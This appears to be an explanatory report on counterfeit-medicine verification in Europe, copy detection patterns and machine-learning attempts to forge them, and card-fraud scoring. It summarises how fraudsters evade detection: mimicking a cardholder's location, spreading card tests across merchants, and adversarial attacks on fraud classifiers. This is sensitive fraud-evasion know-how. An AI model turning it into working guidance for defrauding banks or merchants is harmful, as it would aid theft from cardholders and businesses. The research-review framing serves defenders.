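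Throughout these delays, pharmacies still had to buy from authorised suppliers and to quarantine and investigate suspect products, as the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) reminded them in 2024. *A Refill on Relief*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, cites an FDA warning letter to one business that could not show it had dealt only with authorised suppliers. Both sets of fake Ozempic found in 2025 had travelled outside Novo Nordisk's authorised supply chain, so a pharmacy that bought only from the company's authorised distributors, as FDA advises, should not have received them, whatever was printed on the box.

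### Eleven million alerts a year

European pharmacies scan routinely, so they face a different difficulty. Queirós, in *EMVO and EMVS Update*, gives figures from the European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), the non-profit body that manages the system. It handles about 14 billion transactions a year, and its alert rate in December 2025 was 0.08%. If that rate applied to every transaction all year, there would be

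14,000,000,000 × 0.0008 = 11,200,000 alerts,

or about 31,000 a day. The true number could be lower, because Queirós does not define which transactions the rate covers.

Very few of these alerts can be due to fakes. The European Commission reported in 2024 that the EMA knew of 11 confirmed cases of falsified medicines since 2019. This count covers only medicines with EU-wide authorisation, and one case can involve many packs. But even if each case involved 1,000 packs and every pack raised an alert, that would be about 2,200 alerts a year over five years, or roughly one in 5,000 alerts at the December 2025 rate. The base-rate problem is severe even though only 0.08% of transactions raise an alert.

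Most false alerts come from ordinary errors. The Commission lists mistakes in the data that manufacturers upload, problems with scanners, and pharmacies checking out the same pack twice. An accidental second scan is especially hard to deal with because it can't be distinguished in the database from a copied number.

Pharmacists responded to false alerts by scanning less. In September 2023, they and other dispensers failed to check out 26% of the packs they should have. Some pharmacists admitted to the Commission that they skipped the scan because alerts caused delays and annoyed patients. Hospital pharmacies complained that scanning packs one at a time took too long. Each skipped scan leaves a serial number active, and a counterfeiter could copy it, so the false alerts made the system worse at catching fakes.

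Many countries also let pharmacists dispense a pack that had raised an alert, provided they examined the packaging carefully. This allowed pharmacies to keep supplying medicines while manufacturers corrected their data. It was supposed to be temporary, but six countries still allowed it in March 2024. This check would have been a poor defence against fakes like those of 2023, whose packaging appeared authentic.

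The alert rate fell by 56% between January 2023 and December 2025, which implies a starting rate of about 0.18%. Over roughly the same period, the share of packs checked out rose to 90%. EMVO and its national counterparts have been sorting alerts into categories, tracing their causes, fixing software and scanners, and agreeing on common guidance. Queirós does not say how much each measure contributed.

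Finland has gone further, with an alert rate of about 0.01% in 2025, according to Fimvo (2026), the company that runs the Finnish system. With roughly 450,000 checks on a typical weekday, that is about 45 alerts a day nationwide. Fimvo credits careful work and consistent practice throughout the supply chain. Liechtenstein's rate was 1.17% in early 2024, over a hundred times as high, and fakes are very unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

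Correcting a wrongly uploaded serial number removes a false alert without making the system worse at spotting copies, whereas raising a detector's threshold reduces false alerts but misses more fakes.

### Fakes outside the legal supply chain

The European Commission concluded that the rules make it harder to bring illegal medicines into the legal supply chain, "so illegal products stay in the illegal circuit". Authorities have found most falsified medicines outside the legal chain, often on unauthorised websites, where no pharmacist scans the pack.

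This may mean that counterfeiters moved to illegal channels, but the Commission said it could not yet make a firm assessment. Neither EMA nor national regulators had tracked cases consistently before the rules. EMA counted 30 potential cases between 2011 and 2016, but these cannot fairly be compared with the 11 confirmed since 2019. Countries classify cases differently, and some fakes may have gone unnoticed while pharmacies were still joining the system. Greece joined only in 2025 and Italy in 2026. All the national regulators that answered a survey thought their supply chains had been safe before the rules, so counterfeiters may have been selling mostly through illegal channels all along.

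Suspected fakes have also continued to appear in Europe. In August 2025, the Malta Medicines Authority's *National Patient Safety Alert* (2025) recalled an entire batch of Ozempic from patients because Novo Nordisk suspected one pack was fake. The same month, the Romanian regulator NAMMDR's *Important notification* (2025) warned of a falsified product in Portugal that combined Ozempic with needles. The dates on the needles did not match the manufacturer's records.

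Buyers outside such a system often have only a batch number to check. All genuine packs from a batch share that number, so seeing it twice is no cause for suspicion. In 2024 Reuters found fake Ozempic with one batch number, originally meant for Egypt, in at least 10 countries, according to Gulf Business' *Fake Ozempic* (2024). The same report describes a Texan who drove more than 400 km to Mexico for cheap Ozempic, thought the pens looked odd when he got home, and learned that they were fake only after posting photographs online. In late November 2026 Mexico's regulator was still warning the public about falsified Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Saxenda, according to Tribuna's *Cofepris emite ALERTA SANITARIA por falsificación de Ozempic y Saxenda en México* (2026).

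## Printed patterns designed not to survive copying

A counterfeiter who copies a serial number from an unsold pack can get past a lookup, because the number is genuine. A copy detection pattern is meant to expose such a copy on its first scan. It is a small square of random black and white dots, so fine that the printer can barely reproduce them. EUIPO's *Copy Detection Patterns* explains that an image loses some information every time someone prints or scans it, and that a counterfeit has been through at least one more round than the original. A phone app can measure the extra loss.

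The patterns are cheap because manufacturers can print them with the rest of the packaging, often inside a QR code. CORDIS's *Putting the secure in QR codes* lists motor oil, water filters and car parts among the products that carry codes from one supplier, Scantrust.

### From template to score

The manufacturer generates a digital template, such as a grid of 228 by 228 cells, each randomly black or white. An industrial printer then prints it at about 813 dots per inch, which makes each cell roughly 0.03 mm across. Ink spreads slightly beyond each black cell, an effect called dot gain, so a white cell surrounded by black ones may fill in.

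To check a product, the app photographs the pattern and aligns the photograph with the template. It can then classify each cell as black or white by its brightness and calculate the share of cells that differ from the template, called the normalised Hamming distance. Other measures, such as correlation, compare the shades of grey directly. The app accepts the product if the pattern is similar enough to the template.

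A counterfeiter has only the print and must work out the template from it before printing again. Each wrong guess adds an error, and the second printing adds more dot gain. Someone who recovered the template exactly and had an equivalent printer could make a pattern about as good as the original. The manufacturer therefore has to keep the template secret, although every pack carries a smudged version of it.

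Picard (2008), in *On the Security of Copy Detectable Images*, calculated that under certain conditions a copy would be extremely unlikely to pass as an original. Taran, Bonev and Voloshynovskiy (2019), in *Clonability of anti-counterfeiting printable graphical codes*, showed that neural networks could estimate templates accurately even after training on fairly few examples. That work used desktop printers, so it left open whether patterns printed on industrial machines were safer.

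### The Geneva attack of 2021

In *Machine learning attack on copy detection patterns* (2021), Chaban, Taran and colleagues tested whether copy detection patterns could be forged. Working at the University of Geneva, they used 720 random patterns and two industrial printers, the HP Indigo 5500 and 7600. They trained a neural network on pairs of templates and scanned prints until it could estimate a template from a print alone, then printed the estimates as fakes.

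The network did best on sparse patterns, getting fewer than 2% of cells wrong when 30% were black. On the densest patterns, which were 50% black, it got about 6 to 8% wrong, compared with 18 to 20% for simple thresholding, which labels a cell black if it looks dark. The researchers made their fakes from these 50% patterns, the hardest to estimate.

The check used four standard similarity measures: Hamming distance, correlation, structural similarity and the Jaccard index, which measures overlap. A classifier learned the normal range of scores from genuine patterns and rejected anything outside it. In a second version, the classifier also learned from fakes. The table shows the average results when training and test patterns came from the same printer.

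| Measures used | 5500: fakes accepted | 5500: genuine rejected | 7600: fakes accepted | 7600: genuine rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation and Jaccard index | 43% | 5% | 51% | 5% |
| Hamming distance and structural similarity | 24% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| All four | 26% | 11% | 0% | 10% |
| All four, trained on fakes as well | 2–5% | 2–3% | 0.2–0.4% | 0.2–0.4% |

The paper's captions sometimes describe the second printer in each comparison as the attacker's. But the share of genuine patterns rejected changes with that printer, so it must be the one that printed the test patterns. When the classifier used all four measures and was trained only on genuine patterns from one printer, it rejected more than 99% of the other printer's genuine patterns. A manufacturer that changes printers would have to retrain the classifier.

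The same fakes from the 7600 did very well or very badly depending on which measures the defender chose. The test that produced the zero in the table also rejected one genuine pattern in ten. Results for the 5500 also varied a lot between runs, and its print quality was unstable.

The test conditions favored the attacker, who had the same equipment as the manufacturer and a supply of matching templates and prints. Someone with the right printer could create that supply by printing random templates. Fakes from the same printer as the original scored closer to genuine patterns than fakes from the other printer did, so a counterfeiter with different equipment would probably do worse. The low estimation error depends on these advantages. The high acceptance rates also depend on a defender who uses fixed similarity measures, compares the print only with the digital template and never redesigns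 the pattern.

Even the best result in the table is poor for a mass-market product. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, a million scans of genuine packs would produce 2,000 false alarms. Chaban and colleagues considered this inadequate for large-scale use, and they warned that a defender cannot count on having seen every kind of fake.

In *Can Copy Detection Patterns be copied?*, a paper from the same December 2021 conference as the Geneva group's attack, Khermaza, Tkachenko and Picard (2021) wrote that the question in their title was still unanswered. They argued that a detector can perform much better than the number of wrong cells suggests, depending on how it processes the image. Slides by Tkachenko list some of the improvements: enlarging the template so that it can be matched more precisely, correcting small distortions, and filtering out the broad patches of light and dark that do little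 to separate originals from copies.

### Training on fakes, or without them

A classifier trained on fakes may fail against better ones. In *Mobile authentication of copy detection patterns* (2021), Taran, Tutt and colleagues used an iPhone XS to photograph 300 genuine patterns, along with copies from two office photocopiers. Classifiers trained on copies from the worse photocopier accepted at least 99% of those from the better one, while classifiers trained on the better copies caught nearly all the fakes. The best classifier trained only on genuine patterns accepted no fakes and rejected only 0.14% of genuine patterns. However, the patterns' dots were five times as wide as those in the Geneva attack, and the researchers left fakes made with machine learning for later work.

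*Provable Performance Guarantees of Copy Detection Patterns* (Tutt and Voloshynovskiy, 2024) raises the same worry about unfamiliar fakes, citing *Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns under Machine Learning Attacks* (Pulfer, Chaban and colleagues, 2022). Tutt and Voloshynovskiy model printing errors statistically. Whether a cell prints correctly depends largely on its neighbours, so they sort cells by the 3 × 3 block centred on each. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible blocks, and each occurs about 100 times in a pattern.

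Suppose the centre cell of a certain block comes out wrong with probability p in genuine prints and a higher probability q in fakes. The number of errors then follows a binomial distribution, and the evidence favours a genuine print if the share of wrong cells is below

t = ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] / ln[q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q))].

If p were 1% and q were 3% (invented figures), t would be about 1.8%, so with 100 such cells the app would accept a print with at most one error. It would wrongly reject about 26% of genuine prints and accept about 19% of fakes. One kind of block is therefore not enough, but combining many kinds works much better. Entirely black blocks are useless because they nearly always come out right in both the original and the copy.

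With photographs from an iPhone 12 Pro, the model's predictions for individual blocks closely matched the measured errors. Combining the most reliable blocks gave an average error of 0.36% from one photograph and 0.04% from six. A classifier also trained on fakes reduced the single-photograph error to 0.10%, but Tutt and Voloshynovskiy expected it to be less reliable against new kinds of fake. Their guarantee has a similar limit because it assumes a value for q, and an attacker who estimates the template better makes q smaller.

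### Models of the individual printer

Printers leave small, repeatable marks, which can differ even between two machines of the same model. *Diffusion-Based Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns* (Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses these marks to identify how a pattern was printed. The system adds random noise to the template, then uses a neural network to predict that noise from the noisy template, the scanned print and a description of a possible printing history, such as "printed on the 5500, then copied on the 7600". It selects the history that gives the best prediction and rejects the pattern if that history is not the expected one.

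This system accepted 0.5% of the 2021 fakes and rejected 4.2% of genuine patterns. When the researchers trained it only on fakes reprinted on the original's own printer, it accepted none of the fakes reprinted on the other machine. But these "unseen" fakes differed from the training fakes only in their combination of printers, and the same template-estimation attack had produced both. The method also assumes that the defender knows every printer that might have been used, including the counterfeiter's, and the tests used only one scanner.

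A printer's output also changes over time. *Printing variability of copy detection patterns* (Chaban, Taran and colleagues, 2022) compared patterns printed on the same two models in May 2021, November 2021 and February 2022. The scores of genuine patterns varied considerably between sessions, so a threshold loose enough to accept them all would let through more fakes. The type of paper and the position on the sheet also affected the scores. On the 5500, average correlation with the template ranged from 0.57 to 0.63 depending on position. A manufacturer could set a separate threshold for each position, but would have to record where on the sheet each label was printed.

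### Comparing a print with its own photograph

The template does not show how ink spread on a particular pack, but a manufacturer can record this by photographing each printed pattern at the factory, a step called enrolment. *Assessing the Viability of Synthetic Physical Copy Detection Patterns* (Chaban, Pulfer and Voloshynovskiy, 2024) compared enrolment with two cheaper options: the template itself, and a neural network's prediction of how the printed template would look in a given camera's photo.

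They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random genuine pattern scores higher than a random fake. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. With correlation as the similarity score, the AUC across various iPhones ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 with the template and from 0.95 to 1.00 with the predicted image. With the factory photograph, it was 1.00 in every case but one, and the researchers attributed the exception to poor alignment. But the study used only 144 different patterns, and the factory photograph came from the same type of camera as the later check.

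*Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns via Cross-Camera Dual-Synthetic Referencing* (Oleksiyuk, Chaban and Voloshynovskiy, 2026) describes a network that removes the need for matching cameras. It combines the template with a factory photograph of a print from one camera and predicts how that print should look through another. The table gives the AUC for small patches of about 21 by 21 cells, again using correlation.

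| Reference for the comparison | Checked with iPhone XS | Checked with iPhone 15 Pro Max, macro lens |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.516 | 0.690 |
| Predicted image from the template | 0.772 | 0.816 |
| Factory photograph from the other phone | 0.933 | 0.953 |
| Template and that photograph combined | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| Factory photograph from the same phone | 0.995 | 0.999 |

With larger patches, covering 9% of the pattern, the combined method reached an AUC of about 0.999. Checking a label from a patch would help when glare or damage hides part of it. The AUC does not measure how many honest buyers would get a false alarm, because that depends on the threshold.

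Enrolment also takes away some of the low cost that made these patterns attractive. Tutt and Voloshynovskiy dismissed checks against scanned originals as impractical at mass-production volumes. Oleksiyuk and colleagues reply that one photograph per pattern is enough, and that even a mediocre camera helps.

The security of enrolment depends on random variation in printing, because a counterfeiter who knows the exact template still cannot control how the ink spreads. Picard (2025) points out in *Copy Detection Pattern*, a Scantrust patent application published that January, that this variation is small, and that two prints of one template on an HP Indigo look nearly the same. The results in the table suggest that the small difference is enough to catch the fakes tested so far.

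### Redesigning the pattern

According to the same application, the best copies can get "dangerously close to originals", especially when the counterfeiter sharpens the scan to compensate for dot gain. Picard therefore stops using purely random patterns. Areas that print almost solid black or white are easy to copy, so a program flips a few of the pattern's cells at a time, simulates an original and a sharpened copy, and keeps the change if it widens the gap between their scores.

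Picard printed a random pattern and an improved one 100 times each and copied them. Genuine prints of both patterns had an average correlation with the template of about 0.47. Copies scored 0.36 with the random pattern and 0.26 with the improved one. But the copying process used the same sharpening settings for both, and a real counterfeiter would look for better settings for the new pattern.

None of these tests used an attacker who had adapted to the new defence. Tutt and Voloshynovskiy, Atoki and colleagues, Chaban and colleagues, and Oleksiyuk and colleagues all used fixed sets of fakes. The photocopies in the 2021 phone study were cruder still. An adaptive attacker could train a network to make copies that score well against the predicted image. Enrolment looks harder to beat, since the attacker would have to reproduce the ink spread of one particular print, but nobody in these studies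 tried.

### Do criminals clone the patterns?

There appears to be no public record of criminals cloning a copy detection pattern by estimating its template. That is only weak evidence that it does not happen, because a successful clone would pass the check and a company that discovered one would have little reason to publicise it. The published attacks are also a poor guide to how commercial detectors would perform. Scantrust has spent nine years developing its own machine-learning checks, according to CORDIS's *Secure Authentication of Products for Everyone*, and these are unlikely to resemble the fixed measures of 2021.

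The phone app gives anyone an immediate result, so a counterfeiter could use it to test copies before selling them. But the app also reports detected fakes to the brand owner. Scantrust's *Secure QR codes for anti-counterfeiting, with examples* describes blacklisting the surrounding QR code after a copy fails, so that every later scan of it gives a warning. After a failed test, the counterfeiter might therefore need another genuine pack to copy from.

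Counterfeiters may find it easier to avoid the pattern than to copy it. Scantrust describes how a counterfeiter could print a different QR code that leads to a fake checking site, where every product passes. Buyers can avoid this by scanning from the official app, but the company estimates that they scan only 1% to 20% of products with a QR code at all.

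## Card fraud scoring and the imitation of genuine customers

When a thief types stolen card details into an online checkout, the number, expiry date and security code are exactly the ones the bank issued, so there are no copying errors to detect. The merchant and the bank therefore use other information about the purchase, such as where the buyer seems to be and what they are buying, to estimate how likely it is that the buyer is the cardholder.

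### How a payment gets its score

Some of the evidence comes from the payment itself, such as the amount, the time and the buyer's browser, but more comes from comparing the payment with the customer's history. Carminati, Santini and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), describe software for online bank transfers that counts and totals a customer's transfers over the past hour, day, week and month, and checks whether the recipient or the network address is new. A €900 transfer that would look normal on its own may look strange if it is the customer's fourth in an hour.

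A model trained on past cases turns these figures into a score. One widely used kind is the random forest, a large set of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the data and then vote. The operator chooses the score above which a payment is flagged. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that this threshold is usually far below 50%, because a model trained mostly on honest payments gives nearly everything a low score. Some banks set the threshold by workload instead. If the staff can inspect 1% of the month's transfers, the software flags the 1% with the highest scores.

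Several organisations may score the same payment. Hutchings and colleagues see this as an advantage because a merchant knows in detail what happens on its own site, while a bank or payment processor sees attempts across many merchants. If a score is high, a person may review the payment, ask the cardholder about it, request another means of payment or cancel it.

The software has a fraction of a second to judge a payment, but the bank finds out much later whether the decision was right, because a cardholder first has to notice the charge and dispute it. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. Refused payments never lead to a dispute, so the bank may never learn whether it turned away a thief or a customer.

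### Why a bank lets some fraud through

Suppose a bank handles a million payments of $100 each, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Each fraudulent payment it approves costs it $100. Each honest payment it refuses costs it $15 in lost fees, phone calls and customers who switch to another card. These figures and the three thresholds in the table are invented.

| Threshold | Frauds stopped | Honest payments refused | Fraud losses | Cost of refusals | Total cost |
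|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 500 | 500 | $50,000 | $7,500 | $57,500 |
| Middle | 800 | 2,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Strict | 950 | 10,000 | $5,000 | $150,000 | $155,000 |

The strict threshold stops 150 more frauds than the middle one, saving $15,000, but it also declines 8,000 more genuine payments, which costs $120,000. The bank therefore does best with the middle threshold, even though 200 frauds get through. If merchants bore half of the fraud losses, the bank would prefer the loose threshold, which would cost it $32,500, compared with $40,000 for the middle one.

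A retailer can do the same sum for a single order. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that Amazon uses to help decide whether to pass an order or send it to a human investigator. Let s be the probability that the order is fraudulent, v its price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price that the retailer loses if it passes a fraud, c the cost of an investigation, and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. Passing the order earns vm(1 − s) − vds on average. Investigating it earns −c − f(1 − s), which is always a loss. Passing is the better choice when

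s < (vm + f + c) / (v(m + d) + f).

With an invented margin of 10%, a loss of 90% of the price, $5 for an investigation and $10 for annoyance, the retailer should tolerate these risks:

| Price of the order | Highest probability of fraud at which to pass it |
|---|---|
| $20 | 57% |
| $100 | 23% |
| $500 | 13% |
| $2,000 | 11% |

A $20 order should go through even if it is slightly more likely than not to be fraudulent. For expensive orders, the highest acceptable probability of fraud levels off at about 10%. Butler and colleagues warn against simply multiplying the price by the probability of fraud, because that would send almost every expensive order to an investigator and delay good customers.

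They assume in their formula that an investigated order earns nothing, even if the customer is honest. If the retailer kept the sale when the customer was honest, the limit for a $100 order would fall from 23% to 15%, and the retailer would investigate more orders but still knowingly let some fraud through.

### How offenders pass as the cardholder

Hutchings and colleagues drew on tutorials that criminals share on underground forums and markets for stolen data. One, translated from Russian, told readers to make their computer look American, including its language and clock, and to avoid buying when the cardholder would be asleep. This helps thieves pass checks that compare the buyer's apparent location with the cardholder's, but it does not tell them what the cardholder normally buys.

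They also cite an experiment in which researchers leaked the login details of Gmail accounts they controlled. Most visitors only looked around, but when the leak included the supposed owner's location, some visitors connected from network addresses near it. Malware can go further by stealing cookies, the small pieces of data a website uses to recognise a returning browser, so that the site treats the thief as a customer who has already logged in.

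Other offenders place an order that raises no suspicion, wait for the merchant to confirm it, and then contact the merchant, posing as the cardholder, to change it to what they really want. The software scored the original order but may never score the revised one. Phone orders leave a similar gap, since a call gives the merchant much less data to score than a website visit does.

One-way airline bookings lost their value as a warning sign of fraud once fraudsters began adding return flights they didn't use. Suppose that 1% of last-minute bookings were fraudulent, and that 80% of the fraudulent ones and 20% of the honest ones were one-way. About 4% of one-way bookings would then be fraudulent, four times the average. If fraudsters switched to return tickets until only 20% of their bookings were one-way, just 1% of one-way bookings would be fraudulent, the same as for any other booking. An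 airline that still checked one-way bookings would delay a fifth of its honest last-minute customers and catch no more fraud than if it had picked the same number of bookings at random.

Booking late is harder for fraudsters to give up than booking one-way, because they need to fly before anyone confirms the fraud. Late booking could therefore remain a useful sign of fraud for longer, but many honest customers also book late.

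Some offenders looked for inside help. One post on a stolen data market noted that a consumer credit reporting agency was closing its regional offices and hiring data entry staff in one city. Another offered a reward for the software that cheque-cashing shops used, so that readers could work out exactly how it made decisions.

Ticket fraudsters preferred small travel agencies, which are the least able to absorb repeated losses, and some family-run businesses have closed as a result. Large companies that improve their detection may therefore end up with fewer competitors as well as less fraud.

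Hutchings and colleagues still think the defender has an edge, because it knows its customers better than criminals do, but they also call the contest a "Red Queen's race", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. Both can be true, because a bank's records help only if it keeps finding the frauds it missed and retrains its model on them. Their chapter is a collection of cases, some deliberately vague to protect the companies involved, so it does not show how often each trick works.

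### Card testing

Someone who buys a batch of stolen card numbers can find out which still work by attempting a very small payment with each. Mastercard's *How card testing can reveal emerging fraud and cyber risks* gives the example of a declined $1 charge, which may be the start of a larger scheme even though it looks like a petty fraud prevented.

Payment companies also use the word enumeration, which Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices* (2023) defines as submitting fraudulent online or phone payments to obtain valid payment details. The attacker may be guessing numbers automatically rather than using stolen ones. VentureBeat's *How Visa is using generative AI to battle account fraud attacks* reports that attackers often favour systems whose responses reveal which guesses are right. The attempts also raise processing fees and disrupt companies' risk-management models.

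A common defence is a rate limit, a cap on the number of attempts within a given time. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes how attackers avoid it by spreading their tests over merchants around the world. If they try 10,000 cards at 5,000 shops, each shop receives only two small payments, too few to raise suspicion. Visa can see all 10,000, so it now looks for patterns across its network. In a newer variant, attackers add card numbers to customer accounts at large online shops and watch for signs that they are valid.

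Visa has a different incentive from the banks and merchants that lose money to fraud. "We don't bear the losses of the transaction," its chief risk officer, Paul Fabara, said in American Banker's *Visa threat report highlights NFC relay attack*. The article suggests that a safe network may help Visa attract banks. Blocking also hurts Visa if it stops genuine payments. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes how the company extensively reviews the likely effect on legitimate activity before any block.

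Criminals may not use a working card straight away. Visa analysed card data recovered from two criminal shops, BidenCash and B1ack's Stash, and linked 85–93% of the exposed accounts to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. Visa concludes that criminals hold the cards back until victims and banks have stopped watching. That is plausible, but slow sales could also explain some of the delay.

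Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) covers July to December 2025. Losses tied to enumeration were 16% lower than in the same months of 2024, and Visa blocked 13% more distinct enumeration attacks. These figures suggest that monitoring across the network helps, but they are Visa's own, and the report does not explain how it links a loss to an earlier test. If criminals do wait a year after testing a card, some of the losses from tests in late 2025 would not appear until late 2026. Visa also thinks attackers are moving to easier targets, including outside suppliers and cardholders whom they can talk into paying.

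Visa published its next report, on January to June 2026, in November. According to an ABC Bourse news item, *Visa alerte sur une fraude plus automatisée et mondiale dans son rappo* (gars d1, 2026), Visa found that AI was speeding up existing kinds of fraud rather than creating new ones. Attacks had increased in several areas, but Visa said defences across the network were reducing their impact.

### Laboratory attacks on fraud models

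A thief learns from a successful $1 test that a card works, but learns very little about whether a $900 purchase would pass. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers studied what attackers could do if they knew much more about the fraud-scoring model.

Carminati and colleagues used two sets of real transfers, about a million in total, from one banking group. The bank had removed the known frauds, so the researchers added artificial ones that imitated common attacks. They imagined an attacker who had taken over customers' accounts and seen a month of their transfers. The attacker trained a substitute fraud model on an older set of the bank's data, tested transfers on it, and sent only those it did not flag. The attacker could choose the amount and the time but had to use a new recipient.

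The researchers tried this with three plans per victim: 20 transfers of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000. The table gives the results for an attacker who knew nothing about the bank's actual model. Each range covers all three plans.

| Fraud model | Ordinary artificial frauds missed | Attacker's transfers that passed | Victims for whom the model detected the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
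| XGBoost, another method using many trees | 6.4% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Model that also learns from analysts' reviews | 10.3% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 53.8% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer, which the bank was using | 88.5% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

The study's headline evasion rate is 60–100%, although a few individual results were lower. The random forest went from missing about 4% of frauds to missing over 60%, so the attack clearly worked against it. The evasion rate is weaker evidence of the attack's effect on Banksealer, which already missed most ordinary frauds with settings chosen by the bank's analysts. The comparison with ordinary frauds is rough because they followed other patterns.

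A thief making several transfers also has to get all of them past the bank's model. The random forest flagged at least one transfer for 68–93% of the victims, a risk that Carminati and colleagues thought would deter a real criminal. An attacker with an exact copy of the bank's model could evade detection every time by sending only the transfers that the copy passed. Against the random forest, however, only 31–39% of the planned transfers passed, so the model still limited the theft.

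Malware can give criminals a victim's transfer history, but to train the substitute model they also need a large set of the bank's past transactions, which is much harder to get. The bank's model also stayed the same throughout the attack. The researchers acknowledged that banks with more data and regular retraining might do better.

Cartella and colleagues at Sony trained a substitute model, used it to modify 44 fraudulent transactions, and submitted them to a fraud detection system in actual use. The system gave 35 of them a lower score than the originals and automatically accepted six, or 13.6%. With so few attempts, the underlying acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. The researchers kept the details of the system secret.

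They had much more success on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, treating the rejected applications as frauds. Standard attack software, written mainly for images, failed completely at first because it stopped when the score fell below 50%, but the score had to fall below the model's threshold of 19.2%. Once the researchers corrected this, every attack succeeded. They also steered the changes away from the fields that a human reviewer would probably check. For one method, this cut the number of changes to those fields from 592 to 214.

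The software could query the loan model after every change, which helps explain the gap between 100% and 13.6%, although the two tests also used different kinds of data. In both tests, Cartella and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the model's training data, which few thieves would have unless an insider gave it to them.

The third study concerns fake purchases that make a product look popular and involve no stolen card. In *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform* (2019), Guo, Li and colleagues attacked the neural network that the Chinese shopping site Taobao used to detect these purchases. One of the network's inputs was how often a buyer had interacted with each product category over the past month, for example by adding an item to the shopping cart. About 67% of fraudulent purchases came from buyers with no such activity, compared with 4% of honest ones.

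The attack added a few well-chosen interactions. Guo and colleagues measured its effect by average precision, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught, across all possible thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1. The score of Taobao's detector fell from 0.892 to as low as 0.205. With 30 added interactions, nearly 98% of the previously detected frauds from buyers with no activity got through. Buyers who already had some activity were harder to disguise, but 20 added interactions disguised 54% of them.

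The researchers then retrained the network on both ordinary and altered frauds, a method called adversarial training. Average precision stayed at 0.859 or higher under every attack they tried, including some that added more interactions than the training examples did. On unaltered purchases it was 0.89, almost the same as before. Taobao had been using this method since its November 2018 shopping festival.

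This attack is closer to real practice than the other two, because sellers of fake purchases already used scripts that browsed unrelated products to seem human. But those scripts added activity roughly at random, while the researchers' software could calculate how each addition would change the score. The researchers also tested the defence only against attacks that added interactions. Lunghi and colleagues caution that adversarial training against one kind of change typically does not protect against others.

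Card thieves face obstacles that these experiments mostly left out. They cannot see some of the figures a bank's model uses, such as the number of recent frauds at a particular payment terminal. Automatic checks block cards used for too many payments in a short time, which limits how often thieves can test the model. The bank may then retrain the model before they have learned much about it.

### Retraining when the truth arrives late

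The usual response to a new method of fraud is to retrain the model, but this requires knowing which payments were fraudulent. If a bank waits 120 days for customers to dispute payments, a model it trains on 1 December can't use payments made after early August, except for cases that investigators have confirmed. Those cases come mainly from payments that the old model flagged.

Butler and colleagues describe FraudFox, a system that can adapt without retraining everything. It combines the scores of several fraud models and adjusts each model's weight whenever an order is confirmed as fraudulent or legitimate. It can also give recent orders more influence, so that old patterns gradually count for less. In a test with artificial data, one model was nearly perfect and another nearly useless until the researchers swapped their performance. FraudFox's losses jumped after the swap and then fell,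 and they fell faster when recent orders had more influence. A possible drawback is that a fraudster could return to an old method once the system gives little weight to the orders that revealed it.

FraudFox also learns more from orders close to the line between passing and investigating. Butler and colleagues observe that fraudsters "poke" at a system looking for holes and tend to gather just below that line. An order's weight is βe^(−αD), where D is its distance from the line and α and β are adjustable settings, so the weight falls quickly with distance. Butler and colleagues, two of whom worked only at Amazon, report a visible drop in fraud losses after the company introduced the system, but do not say how large it was. The method still has to wait for the true outcomes.

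Banks can look for signs of trouble in the meantime. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express adapted the statistical methods that factories use to notice when a production line is going wrong. With limited computing power, their method detected changes more reliably than earlier methods.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a basic limit of such monitoring. Without confirmed outcomes, software can detect a change in the payments but not a change in which payments are fraudulent. If fraudsters switched to return tickets while honest travellers bought slightly fewer of them, the total could stay the same and the software would miss the change. In one set of supply-chain models, by contrast, every statistical test found a significant change, but none of the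 changes mattered in practice.

Another approach estimates a model's accuracy from its own confidence in its scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that this typically overestimates accuracy when the nature of the fraud changes, because the model still gives confident scores based on patterns that no longer hold.

Before switching to a new model, large payment processors often run it alongside the old one, so it scores real payments without affecting them. This can reveal errors and excessive false alarms, but not how fraudsters will respond to the new model, because the old one still determines which payments go through.

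Retraining can even help the fraudster. If a bank treats undisputed transfers as honest, unnoticed frauds enter the training data as examples of normal behaviour. Carminati and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit this by getting frauds past the model that gradually shift what it classifies as normal, so that larger frauds can pass later. They left that attack for future work.

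## Stronger payment authentication and the shift to deceiving the payer

Fraud scoring only estimates how likely a buyer is to be the cardholder. Since 2020, European law has also required people to prove their identity before most electronic payments, a rule called strong customer authentication. Card fraud is less common where banks apply it. But proof of identity does not stop scams that trick account holders into making the payment themselves, and losses from these scams have grown.

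### What two proofs of identity establish

The payer must give two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone) or a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). The proofs must be independent, so that stealing one does not give a thief the other. An online shopper might enter a password and then a one-time passcode that the bank sends by text message.

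Online payments also need dynamic linking, which means the code works only for the amount and recipient the payer specified. A thief who intercepts the code for a €40 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €900 to someone else.

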